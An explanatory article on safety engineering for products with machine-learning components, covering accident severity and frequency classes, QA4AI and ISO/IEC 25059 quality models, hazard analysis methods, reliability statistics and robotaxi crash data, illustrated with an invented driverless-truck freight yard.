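# System-level safety of products that contain machine learning: accident severity, accident frequency, human control and functional safety

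## What system-level quality means

System-level quality is the quality of a finished product in use, rather than of any one part. In a product that contains machine learning, the system includes the sensors, software, machinery, operators and surroundings. The learned component is the part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds people in camera images. The truck that brakes in response to the network's output is part of the system. Engineers judge the safety of such a system by how severe its possible accidents would be, how often they would happen, and whether a person or an automatic device could still prevent the harm.

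Developers more often report accuracy, the share of test cases that a model gets right. Accuracy does not measure the consequences of a wrong answer. Suppose a network fails to detect one person. If a shop uses the network to count visitors, the day's total is off by one. If a driverless truck uses it, the person may die, although the truck may be standing still or a second sensor may stop the truck.

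Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), engineers at the car-parts maker DENSO, argue in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* that worst-case performance matters more than average performance wherever a failure can kill or seriously injure someone. They add that the seriousness of a mistake depends on the surroundings. Misclassifying a pedestrian may be critical on a city street by day, while misclassifying a vehicle may be critical on a motorway at night. Their sample specification therefore sets separate targets for separate conditions, which a single accuracy figure could not express. In their illustrative numbers, the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles on a fine day, and 85% of each on a fine night.

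*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) reports that testing still focuses mostly on properties of the model and gives little attention to what the surrounding system requires of it, such as throughput or robustness.

### A freight yard

A hypothetical freight yard has 50 driverless trucks; all figures in this example are invented. Each truck works 8 hours a day, every day of the year, and meets a person in its path 10 times a day. The fleet therefore has 182,500 encounters a year. A learned detector uses camera images to locate people and passes their positions to the control software, which brakes. In 1 encounter out of 10,000, the detector misses the person until it is too late to stop. Each truck also has a conventional laser scanner, which measures the distance to any object ahead and can trigger the brakes on its own.

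The 1 in 10,000 figure describes the camera detector and is not enough to work out how many people the trucks will hurt. That also depends on the trucks' speed, how often the scanner catches what the camera missed, and whether the person hears the truck and jumps clear. It also matters whether the camera's misses are random or cluster, for example on wet evenings when the scanner does badly too.

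### Basic terms

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. A truck rolling towards a person whom the camera has not detected is in a hazardous state, even if the person then walks off without noticing. An accident is an unintended event that causes harm, such as the truck striking the person. Harm is the resulting injury or damage, such as a broken leg. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, so a truck that scrapes a pallet every week may carry less risk than one that could crush a worker once in twenty years.

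A safety function is meant to bring the equipment to a safe state or keep it there, as the scanner's own braking does. The software that picks the shortest route to the loading dock is not a safety function because it serves a different purpose. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic and software functions working correctly. A concrete barrier beside the footpath also protects people, but it falls outside functional safety because its protection doesn't depend on any such function.

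Engineers describe breakdowns as a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is a defect in some part, such as a cracked cable on the scanner. The fault may produce an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, such as the brake controller holding an old reading that shows a clear path. A failure follows when the system no longer does what it should, and the truck does not brake. The chain can stop early, since a cracked cable can carry a good signal for weeks and an old reading does no damage as long as the path really is clear. Whether something is a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the system's boundary, since a failure of the scanner is a fault within the truck.

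Learned components can cause danger without any such breakdown, through a functional insufficiency, which is a limit of the specification or of performance. Suppose the training pictures showed hardly anyone kneeling, and the truck drives at a worker who has knelt to tie down a load. The lens, network and computer all work as built, so replacing them with identical parts would not help. The limit is in the specification if the engineers never required the detector to find kneeling people, and in performance if they did but the network cannot do it.

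### From software quality to the QA4AI guideline

Part of this way of judging comes from safety engineering, where functional-safety standards use integrity levels to set the rigour required of a safety function. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that these standards did not consider the use of machine learning software for safety-relevant behaviour, and that this omission held back safety concepts for mobile robots and other autonomous machines.

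The other part comes from software quality, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC address in a family of standards called SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation). SQuaRE separates product quality, which covers properties of the software such as reliability and security, from quality in use, which covers what happens when people use the software for a purpose. Quality in use includes "freedom from risk", which covers economic, health and safety, and environmental risks.

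Machine learning fits this scheme awkwardly. *SQuaRE 品質モデルの AI へのマッピング* (込山 and 向山, 2022), a paper by two engineers at the electronics company NEC, attributes the difficulty to how the software is developed. In conventional development, engineers turn a customer's needs into a specification and refine it step by step into code. In machine learning, they supply many example inputs and outputs, and training produces a model that reproduces the examples as closely as possible. SQuaRE defines quality for use under stated conditions, which a training set rarely includes.

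Japan's QA4AI consortium, in full the Consortium of Quality Assurance for Artificial-Intelligence-based products and services, published a guideline in May 2019 and has revised it since. Ishikawa, Masuda and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Quality Assurance of Machine Learning-based Artificial Intelligence*, brought the work to an international software-engineering conference. The guideline sets five axes for an AI product, which Matsu (2022), in *Introduction of QA4AI guideline(VUI)*, summarises along with the consortium's advice to keep them in balance:

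- Data Integrity: enough suitable data, with training data kept independent of validation data.
- Model Robustness: the model's accuracy, its robustness, and whether an update makes it worse.
- System Quality: the quality of the AI product as a whole.
- Process Agility: how quickly the development process can respond.
- Customer Expectation: a good relationship with the customer.

Each axis has a checklist. *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* (2020) lists 49 items across the checklists, and the July 2022 edition of the guidelines has 46, according to 込山 and 向山. The software company SmartHR's *LLMを搭載したプロダクトの品質保証の模索と学び* (2025) lists a later edition, from April 2025, among the references for assuring products built on large language models.

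Nine items in the July 2022 edition belong to System Quality. The table lists them in translation, each with the SQuaRE characteristic that 込山 and 向山 match it to and an example from the invented yard.

| System Quality viewpoint | Counterpart in SQuaRE | In the freight yard |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness of the value the system provides | Effectiveness | The trucks deliver freight on time |
| Influence of the AI on the system | None | Normal braking depends on the camera |
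| Validity of the unit of evaluation | None | Testers choose between camera, truck and yard |
| Limiting the effect of accidents | Freedom from risk | A lower speed softens a collision |
| Avoiding the occurrence of accidents | Freedom from risk | A separate footpath keeps people out of the way |
| Limiting the influence of the AI | None | The scanner brakes whatever the camera reports |
| Acceptance by stakeholders | Usefulness and trust | Yard workers and the insurer find the evidence convincing |
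| Legal conformity of the AI system | None | The trucks comply with machinery law |
| Regard for decline in the system's quality | None | Staff retest detection when work clothes change |

The wording separates severity from frequency. "Limiting the effect of accidents" (事故による影響の抑制) concerns how bad an accident is, and "avoiding the occurrence of accidents" (事故発生の回避性) concerns how often accidents happen. A lower speed limit may serve both aims, since a slower truck hits less hard and stops sooner. The footpath makes collisions rarer but does not change their force. None of the nine titles mentions a person's chance to intervene.

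Limiting the influence of the AI can also limit its usefulness. FDMA, Japan's fire and disaster agency, recorded comments from industry about AI in plants. One plant owner described leaving only non-critical equipment to AI, but added that such equipment may not need inspecting at all. 込山 and 向山 find a similar tension in the quality guideline of AIST, a Japanese national research institute. Avoiding risk and performing well often conflict, so developers have to state which balance an application needs.

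The dangers an evaluation finds can depend on what is evaluated. Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019), in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, object to computing accuracy over a whole data set, because "detect any object" is too broad and vague a function to be judged present or missing. They would split the data with the help of people who know the application and evaluate each part. For a pedestrian detector, the split would be by type of pedestrian and by weather. In the yard, this would reveal the case of the kneeling worker, but it would still test only the camera. Finding a dirty scanner window or a blind corner between containers requires evaluating the truck or the yard.

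Voice control is a less deadly example of judging a product by its results. Matsu describes a five-step scale that grades what a product does in response to a spoken command. At the lowest step, the product starts the wrong function, such as fortune-telling when the user asked for music. One step up, it picks the right function but does the wrong thing with it, as when a driver asks for the seat to recline and the seat back rises. Counting misheard words would not distinguish these failures, and the rising seat might well be worse in a moving car, even though the scale rates it as the better result.

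Stakeholder acceptance covers explainability and whether anyone can give assurance about the system, which is the purpose of an assurance argument. It also raises the question of who is responsible for the whole system. The Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA, 2021) notes that the QA4AI and AIST guidelines deal with the quality of the finished product as the end user receives it. JDLA's own handbook, written for start-ups that develop models under contract, distinguishes quality in use from quality at the time of development. A firm that sells the yard a detector can report how it performed on agreed test data, but has no control over the trucks' speed.

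### What ISO/IEC 25059 adds

ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO/IEC, 2023) extends SQuaRE to AI and keeps the existing quality characteristics. For product quality, it adds user controllability, functional adaptability (learning from new data or past actions), robustness, transparency and intervenability. For quality in use, it adds transparency and the mitigation of societal and ethical risk.

The standard changes the meaning of one older entry, functional correctness, which is the degree to which a product gives correct results with the precision needed. For machine learning systems, it now adds that "a certain error rate is expected in their outputs". The yard camera's misses therefore do not by themselves show that it was built badly. The safety case also cannot rely on correctness alone, and two of the new entries concern what people can do when the output is wrong.

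User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in good time in a system's functioning, as when a dispatcher sends a truck to another dock. Kuwajima and Ishikawa had proposed a similar idea four years earlier, when they wanted to widen "usability" because people now expect autonomous systems to act unprompted yet remain under control. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene in good time to prevent harm or a hazard, as when a supervisor halts a truck before it reaches a person.

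The companion guidance on evaluation from ISO/IEC (2024) puts user controllability under usability and intervenability under security. The extension builds on the 2011 edition of SQuaRE's product model, which has no characteristic called safety. This may explain why intervenability, a property meant to prevent injury, is under security. A draft revision from ISO/IEC (2025) widens the scope from AI systems to AI systems and services.

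Both properties are narrower than what safety engineers call controllability, the chance that the people involved can still avoid the harm once a hazardous event has begun. A worker who jumps out of a truck's path adds to controllability in that sense without intervening in the system. The standard ties intervenability to two abilities, observing the system's state and moving it from an unsafe state to a safe one. The supervisor in the yard therefore needs both a display that shows which truck is failing to slow down and a button that stops it.

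## Severity of accidents

Severity is how bad the harm from an accident would be. It is a property of the accident, not of the model's error, because the same error can have different results. If a truck's detector misses a person, that person can die, or come to no harm if the truck is standing still. Plain accuracy and the common scores for object detectors do not reflect this difference. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers a detector's score exactly as much as missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course.

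### Severity classes

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has four severity classes. The table follows the wording of *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) and adds one of the standard's methods for separating the classes. That method uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), on which crash researchers grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (beyond treatment).

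| Class | Harm | Where the class begins |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No injuries | |
| S1 | Light and moderate injuries | More than a 10% chance of any injury |
| S2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | More than a 10% chance of AIS 3 or worse |
| S3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or death | More than a 10% chance of AIS 5 or 6 |

A type of accident is therefore rated S3 if one collision in eight leaves someone with a critical injury, even if most victims recover.

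Aviation uses a different scale. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US aviation regulator's guidance on aircraft systems, grades "failure conditions" from no safety effect up to catastrophic. A minor condition slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload, for example by requiring a routine change of flight plan. A major condition significantly reduces safety margins and may cause distress or injury to people on board. In a hazardous condition, the crew may be too overloaded to be relied on to do their tasks accurately or completely, or a small number of people other than the crew may suffer serious or fatal injuries. A catastrophic condition causes two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. More severe conditions must be rarer.

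The aviation scale thus covers lost safety margins as well as injuries. It also reflects the number of victims, whereas ISO 26262 puts a collision in its top class, S3, whether it kills one worker or a busload of passengers.

### A hazard analysis for the yard

Engineers use a hazard analysis to identify the accidents they need to rate. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the standard's procedure. Analysts list the ways the equipment can malfunction, consider each malfunction in different operating scenarios, and rate each resulting event's severity, exposure and controllability.

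In the yard, the analysts would begin with the truck's functions, which include following a route, carrying a load and braking for people. They would then go through a list of guide words and ask what each means for the detector's part in the braking. Under "loss of function", the detector misses a person. Under "not requested", it reports a person who is not there, so the truck stops needlessly. The harm from either failure depends on where the truck is and what is around it, so the analysts consider each failure in several situations and judge the worst credible harm in each. Credible harm excludes outcomes that require a long chain of coincidences, but includes ordinary bad luck, such as a person falling under the wheels.

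The ratings below are illustrative, like the yard itself.

| Detector error | Situation | Worst credible harm | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed person | Truck standing still | None | S0 |
| Missed person | 20 km/h on the main lane | The truck runs the worker over | S3 |
| Missed person | Walking pace, worker between truck and dock | The truck crushes the worker's chest | S3 |
| False stop | Empty lane, secure load | None, though the delivery is late | S0 |
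| False stop | Manned forklift close behind | The forklift driver hits the truck and breaks several ribs | S2 |
| False stop | Loose steel pipes on board, worker walking beside the truck | The pipes slide off onto the worker | S3 |

Low speed does little to protect the worker at the dock, because a heavy truck can crush someone at walking pace. The table also shows why braking whenever in doubt is not a complete safety policy. Kaul and colleagues' statement that a phantom object leads to "unnecessary braking, not real danger" is true only if nobody is following closely and the load stays in place. Abbaspour and colleagues list some kinds of unintended braking under the second-strictest of the standard's four integrity levels.

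The engineers also analyse a different kind of false positive. A car offers hands-off driving only on motorways, but its perception software locates it on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby. The driver accepts the offer, the car leaves its lane, and a collision follows. The engineers rate the severity as S2. Nothing in the car has broken, and the ordinary hazard analysis set no special safety requirement because the driver remains responsible. The engineers identified the danger as needing further work only in a second analysis, when they looked for functional insufficiencies.

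### Accidents in which every part works

The tables above start from a component that does its job badly. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method, applies this approach to a whole system. Analysts list what each component does, how it could fail and what would follow. They can overlook accidents that happen without any component failing.

Suppose a worker crawls under a truck to free a strap, and a supervisor stops the truck remotely to protect him. The dispatching software registers the truck as idle and sends it a new job, which clears the truck to drive. The camera and scanner don't cover the spot where the worker is lying, so he is in danger even though every part has met its specification.

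System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is meant to catch such cases. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that the method looks for unsafe interactions between correctly functioning components as well as for breakdowns. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, which send commands and receive feedback. For each command they ask whether danger could arise if the controller:

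- does not give it when it is needed;
- gives it when it should not;
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- keeps it up for too long or stops it too soon.

In the yard, "drive" is an unsafe control action while someone is under the truck. The analysts then ask why a controller might give that command. In this case, the dispatching software receives no feedback about why the truck is idle. One remedy is a lock that only the supervisor who halted the truck can release. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to products with machine learning, calls for repeating the analysis after each such change because a new safeguard is also a new controller. One of its examples of an unsafe control action is an output check that suppresses a correct answer.

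Some evidence suggests that hazard analysis is worth the effort. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. Doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though this judgement was made in hindsight and concerns reliability rather than injuries.

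STPA is harder to apply to learned components. *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning*, by Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2018), calls the method highly promising but says it needs an extension to express a model's uncertainty. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveys the earlier applications and finds that most considered only operation after deployment and that all treated a whole component as the smallest unit. A diagram drawn this way would show the yard's detector as a single box and would omit the lack of kneeling workers in its training pictures. The paper's own version, DeepSTPA, is designed to address both gaps. Its case studies include an automatic emergency-braking system that uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward.

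*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) reports three FMEA and three STPA analyses of the development of a text-to-image system. The lead author needed 10 to 12 hours to apply either method to one part of the development, so a first pass need not take long.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

After a hazard analysis shows which errors can hurt someone, testers can give those errors more weight when scoring a model. Testers usually score object detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding the objects that are present and not reporting others, averaged over the types of object. mAP does not account for whether the vehicle was about to hit the object.

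The safety score in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalises a detector for missing objects in zones where a collision is possible, and takes the time to detection into account. It can rank detectors differently from mAP. In one comparison, the detector with the best mAP, 0.37, had a safety score of 0.47, while another with an mAP of 0.22 had a safety score of 0.58.

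Kaul and colleagues convert each miss into the braking it would demand. For a person standing in the truck's path, their calculation reduces to

a = v² / (2(R − v·t)),

where a is the deceleration needed, v the truck's speed, R the distance to the person and t the reaction time. At 5 m/s, with their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a person 12 m away requires braking at 1.2 m/s², which is gentle. At 4 m the figure is 5 m/s², a hard stop for a loaded truck. Doubling the speed at 12 m has a similar effect, raising the demand to 5.6 m/s². The score for a miss is the highest demand reached while the object stays undetected.

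Phantom objects get a separate score, which is the average braking demand multiplied by how long the phantom lasts. In one recording, a phantom lasted 19 seconds and accumulated a notional speed loss of 7.2 m/s (about 26 km/h), although the braking demand at any moment was moderate. On two public driving data sets, 65% to 93% of all errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error.

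That range does not give the share of harmless faults, because a low score can reflect where a worker happened to stand during the test. The error that made a detector miss a worker 50 m away may later make it miss one at 4 m. Kaul and colleagues recommend the scores for screening errors and do not offer them as a substitute for tests in which the vehicle reacts. The scores also measure braking rather than injury, so a cardboard box and a child at the same distance count the same. *EPSM* (2025) describes an earlier metric that comes closer to measuring severity because it includes a factor for how serious the potential collision would be.

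Simulations can test whether any such score predicts accidents better than mAP. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report figures from their earlier simulations, which compared detectors' scores with the collision rates of vehicles using those detectors. Their safety score measures whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the vehicle and places it no farther away than it is. The distance condition matters because a box 1 m too far away may cause a crash, while one 1 m too near may cause needless braking.

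| Score | Correlation with collision rate (absolute value) |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS, a broader standard benchmark score | 0.806 |
| Safety score alone | 0.814 |
| Average of NDS and safety score | 0.925 |

mAP accounts for about 49% of the variation in collision rates (the squared correlation), and the combined score accounts for about 86%. That is a large gain, although the score's designers also ran the comparison. The safety score alone is only slightly better than NDS, so the improvement comes from the combination.

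Liao and colleagues also account for consequences during training, by weighting each point on an object by (distance to the object's centre ÷ distance to the point)^α. A larger α puts more emphasis on the near side. With α = 2, an object's near edge at 8 m counts about 1.6 times as much as its centre at 10 m. Adding this weighting to SparseDrive, a model that plans a path from sensor data, cut its collision rate by nearly 30%.

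### One faulty update, fifty trucks

Severity classes rate one event at a time. This suits a fault such as a cracked cable, which affects one truck, but a software update can reach all 50 trucks overnight. Suppose a new version of the detector fails to recognise the yard's new rain jackets and misses 1 person in 50. With 500 encounters a day, the misses rise from about one every 20 days to ten a day, yet each is still rated S3, as before. The objection is that the scale leaves out the worst effect of the update, which is the rise in misses across the fleet.

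If the number of events is counted under frequency rather than severity, an average can hide a cluster of them. The FAA's measure covers a whole fleet, but it is still an average: the expected number of failures across all aircraft of a type, divided by their total flying hours. The old detector missed about 18 people in a year, and the faulty one misses as many in two days. If the yard then withdraws the faulty detector, the long-run average may look tolerable.

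Analysts do better to rate "a faulty update reaches every truck" as one event for the whole yard. This is still S3 on the ISO scale, which has no higher class. On the aviation scale, an event that could kill one worker is hazardous and one that could kill two is catastrophic, so the update moves up a class. The FAA also counts failures with a common cause as a single failure, and does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic. Its rules concern individual aircraft, so applying them to a yard is an analogy, but it suggests the useful principle that no single faulty file should be able to make every truck dangerous at once.

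Re-approval before release helps, and according to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, requires it for any modified AI system. It will not catch the problem with the jackets if the test pictures do not include them. Testers also have to check more than what the developers meant to change, because a small change to a learned model can alter its behaviour anywhere. Kuwajima and colleagues discuss this problem under the name "Change Anything Change Everything" and suggest meeting new requirements, where possible, by modifying the system around the model instead of the model itself.

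Staged release limits how many trucks a bad version can reach. If five trucks receive the update first, they have 50 encounters a day, and a detector that misses 1 person in 50 will almost certainly miss someone within a week. But if the new version misses 1 in 1,000, ten times as many as the old one, there is a 37% chance that the five trucks will run for 20 days without a single miss. Someone also has to notice the misses, for instance by logging every time the scanner brakes for a person whom the camera did not report.

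The same log can support a limit for the whole fleet. Three such events in one day could make every truck slow to walking pace and return to the previous version of the detector. If there were ten misses a day and the scanner caught them, the limit would take effect after about two and a half working hours. The trucks should slow down gradually, because making all 50 brake hard at once would be a false stop across the entire yard.

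## Frequency of accidents

A severity class describes an accident without indicating how often it will happen. Three different rates measure that, and people often confuse them:

- The error rate counts wrong outputs per input, such as the share of encounters in which the yard's camera detector misses the person.
- The dangerous failure rate counts, per operating hour, the failures that could injure someone if nothing else prevented it.
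- The accident rate counts actual accidents, usually per year or per mile.

Developers can measure the error rate on test data before any truck starts work, but calculating the other two rates also requires information about the yard.

### From errors to accidents

The yard's detector misses 1 person in 10,000 encounters. A truck meets 10 people in an 8-hour day, or 1.25 an hour, so it has 1.25 dangerous misses in 10,000 operating hours. The 50 trucks together run 146,000 hours a year, which makes about 18 dangerous misses a year before any other protection, such as the laser scanner. If 1 miss in 20 injured someone, the yard would have roughly one injury a year. In general:

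accidents per year = encounters per year × errors per encounter × chance of harm per error

If a footpath cut each truck's encounters from ten a day to one, misses would fall from 18 a year to about 2 without changing the network. A detector with a tenth of the error rate would have the same effect but would probably be harder to build.

The formula suits errors that begin and end within one encounter. If a fault persists, the number of people at risk also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the detector's software freezes once in 1,000 operating hours, and the truck keeps driving on an old image. The fleet then has 146 freezes a year. If the software restarts after 6 seconds, a frozen truck meets someone about once in three years. If each freeze lasts half an hour, the same 146 freezes lead to about 91 such encounters a year.

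### Exposure classes

ISO 26262 uses the term exposure for the probability of being in a situation where a failure could cause harm. The standard defines five exposure classes and two ways to choose between them.

| Class | Probability of the situation | Share of operating time | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Incredible | | |
| E1 | Very low | Not specified | Less than once a year for most drivers |
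| E2 | Low | Under 1% | A few times a year for most drivers |
| E3 | Medium | 1% to 10% | Once a month or more for an average driver |
| E4 | High | Over 10% | On almost every drive |

A person is in the truck's path ten times a day, which is E4 if exposure is rated by frequency. If each encounter lasts 10 seconds, encounters take up 0.35% of the working day, so exposure rated by duration may be only E2.

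Which column to use depends on the failure. A detector that cannot recognise kneeling people will fail whenever it encounters one, so analysts should count how often the situation occurs. A camera failure that the truck detects within a second, and responds to by stopping, is dangerous only if it happens during an encounter, so the share of time is the better measure.

The standard also requires analysts to ignore how many vehicles carry the equipment, so the exposure class is the same for one truck as for fifty. This makes sense for setting the design requirements of a single vehicle, but nobody can calculate the number of accidents per year from an E4 rating.

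### Successive video frames

Developers often report a camera detector's errors per video frame. Converting these to errors per encounter can easily go wrong, because multiplying the per-frame probabilities is valid only if misses in different frames are independent. Suppose the detector examines 10 frames a second and misses a visible person in 1% of them. The truck hits the person only if the detector misses all ten frames in the last second when braking would still help. Treating the misses as independent gives a probability of 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰, which would mean one dangerous miss at the yard in hundreds of trillions of years.

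The multiplication is valid only if the frames are independent. Frames a tenth of a second apart show the same person in the same jacket, pose and light, so whatever caused the first miss is usually still there. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes such dependence with a second probability, the chance that the next execution fails when the last one failed. If that chance is 60% for the detector, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.01 × 0.6⁹, or about 1 in 10,000, which is the yard's figure. If it is 80% and the detector still misses 1% of frames overall, the probability is about 13 in 10,000, and the yard has about 245 dangerous misses a year instead of 18.

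Dependence between observations also reduces the amount of evidence in a test. A ten-minute recording with 6,000 frames provides far less evidence than 6,000 independent tests if it shows one worker walking up and down. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each decision of a safety monitor as one test, rather than each camera or laser reading. Even then, they consider independence an approximation at best.

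### What failure-free hours can show

An operator can also estimate the dangerous failure rate by running the trucks and counting failures. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). When this chance is below 5%, seeing no failures is strong evidence that the true rate is lower than λ. The chance is 5% when λn = ln 20, or about 3.0. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

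After one year without a dangerous failure, the yard could claim a rate below 3 failures per 146,000 hours, or about 1 per 49,000 hours. To show a rate of at most one per million hours, it would need 3 million failure-free hours, or about 20 years with this fleet. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours, or 32 years. The higher integrity levels require even lower rates.

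Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do so with no deaths. This would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. Showing that they were 20% better would take billions of miles.

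Two papers described the problem for software in general in 1993. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability. After the program has run for some time without failing, the assessor can give it only about an even chance of running as long again. A thousand hours without failure are therefore weak evidence that the program will run for another thousand without failing, and almost no evidence that it will do so for another million.

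Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA studied software on which lives depend, such as flight controls, where the target may be one failure in a billion hours. The yard's fleet would need about 20,000 years to demonstrate that rate. Running several versions of a program side by side does not avoid the problem, because the calculated failure rate then depends on the versions failing independently. Proving that independence would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

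Machine learning makes the difficulty worse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that learned software rules out most established methods of gaining assurance, so assessors have to rely more on operating records.

### Combining the record with earlier evidence

Assessors can use Bayesian inference to combine a driving record with other evidence. They state how likely each possible failure rate was before the test, then adjust these probabilities using the record. But hardly anyone can justify a complete set of starting probabilities. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies conservative Bayesian inference to vehicles. This method requires only the beliefs that the assessor can defend, and finds the least favourable starting probabilities that fit them.

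Suppose the assessor has confidence a that the trucks' failure rate is no higher than a target t. After n failure-free hours, the lowest confidence that the rate is no higher than b is

a·e^(−tn) / (a·e^(−tn) + (1 − a)·e^(−bn)).

This describes a sceptic who thinks good trucks barely meet the target and bad trucks barely exceed b, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart.

In the yard, let the target t be one failure in 10 million hours and b be one in a million. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the target reaches 95% confidence in b after about 830,000 hours, or less than six years. Starting at 50% confidence, the assessor needs 22 years, slightly longer than under the rule of three, and starting at 95% requires no driving. The saving comes from the starting belief, which the assessor has to justify with design reviews, tests and experience of similar systems. *Assessing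 the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* acknowledges that for very high reliability this other evidence would have to support very strong beliefs.

### The detail in operating records

Salako and Muhammad examine how a lack of detail in the operating log affects such a calculation. Their example is a self-driving car's safety monitor, which either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should, but a coarse log may record only that it failed. The assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor makes no more than about one wrong decision in 9 billion, and wants to reach 95% confidence in a chosen limit.

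Until a failure occurs, the level of detail in the log makes no difference to the assessor's confidence. After one failure, an assessor with a coarse log can return to 95% confidence if enough correct decisions follow. But if the log gives the type of failure, and the assessor's only belief about imperfection is that the monitor's total failure rate is above some tiny minimum, the worst-case confidence drops to zero and never recovers. This is because the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor practically never fails in this particular way, in which case the failure shows that the monitor is bad.

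The coarse log allows a more favourable conclusion because it contains less information. Salako and Muhammad warn that such conclusions can be dangerously optimistic. Recovery becomes possible with the detailed log if the assessor can justify a separate minimum rate for each type of failure.

The permanent loss of confidence is an extreme case, and the targets in the example are illustrative. The example still gives the yard a practical reason to log a phantom pallet and a missed person as different events. Telling them apart takes judgement, because a truck that brakes without hurting anyone may not have needed to brake. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked, and Salako and Muhammad leave errors in these reconstructions out of their model.

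### Simulation and leading indicators

Simulation and scenario testing let engineers create rare situations as often as they like. If workers kneel in front of a truck in 1 out of 10,000 encounters, engineers can simulate only those encounters and then divide the failure rate by 10,000. A detector that failed in 30% of the simulated encounters would add about 5 dangerous misses a year.

This assumes that the network reacts to simulated pictures as it would to real ones, and that the engineers thought of kneeling workers. It also depends on the figure of 1 in 10,000. If workers kneel ten times as often, there are 55 extra misses a year. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need validated simulation models or detailed data. They also cite researchers who want a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop testing and for estimating how much risk remains.

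Leading indicators are events that happen more often than accidents and may give early warning of them, such as hard braking or a person whom only the scanner detected. The yard has a dangerous miss about every 20 days but an injury only about once a year, so a change in misses shows up much sooner. To infer a change in injuries from it, the operator has to assume that the ratio of misses to injuries stays the same. If an update eliminated misses of people who were going to step aside anyway, but the truck continued to miss people with their backs turned, misses would fall by a larger percentage than injuries.

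### Robotaxi crash rates

Robotaxis have now driven far enough that some accident rates can be measured directly. In September 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published results for journeys without a human driver up to the end of June. The results cover 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
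|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police records for passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the injury benchmark because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo's researchers have published these methods in peer-reviewed papers, including one from 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles.

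The result for serious injuries is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is exact, these rounded counts give a 95% interval of 85% to 99% fewer crashes. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the interval does not account for errors in matching the two groups.

Comparing accident rates that use different units can be misleading. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven in total, but each car has crashed after 100 miles. A company that records only its own cars has the second kind of rate, and comparing it with the first would make its fleet look twice as dangerous. Raw totals can also mislead. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025,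 but the company also put more cars on the road.

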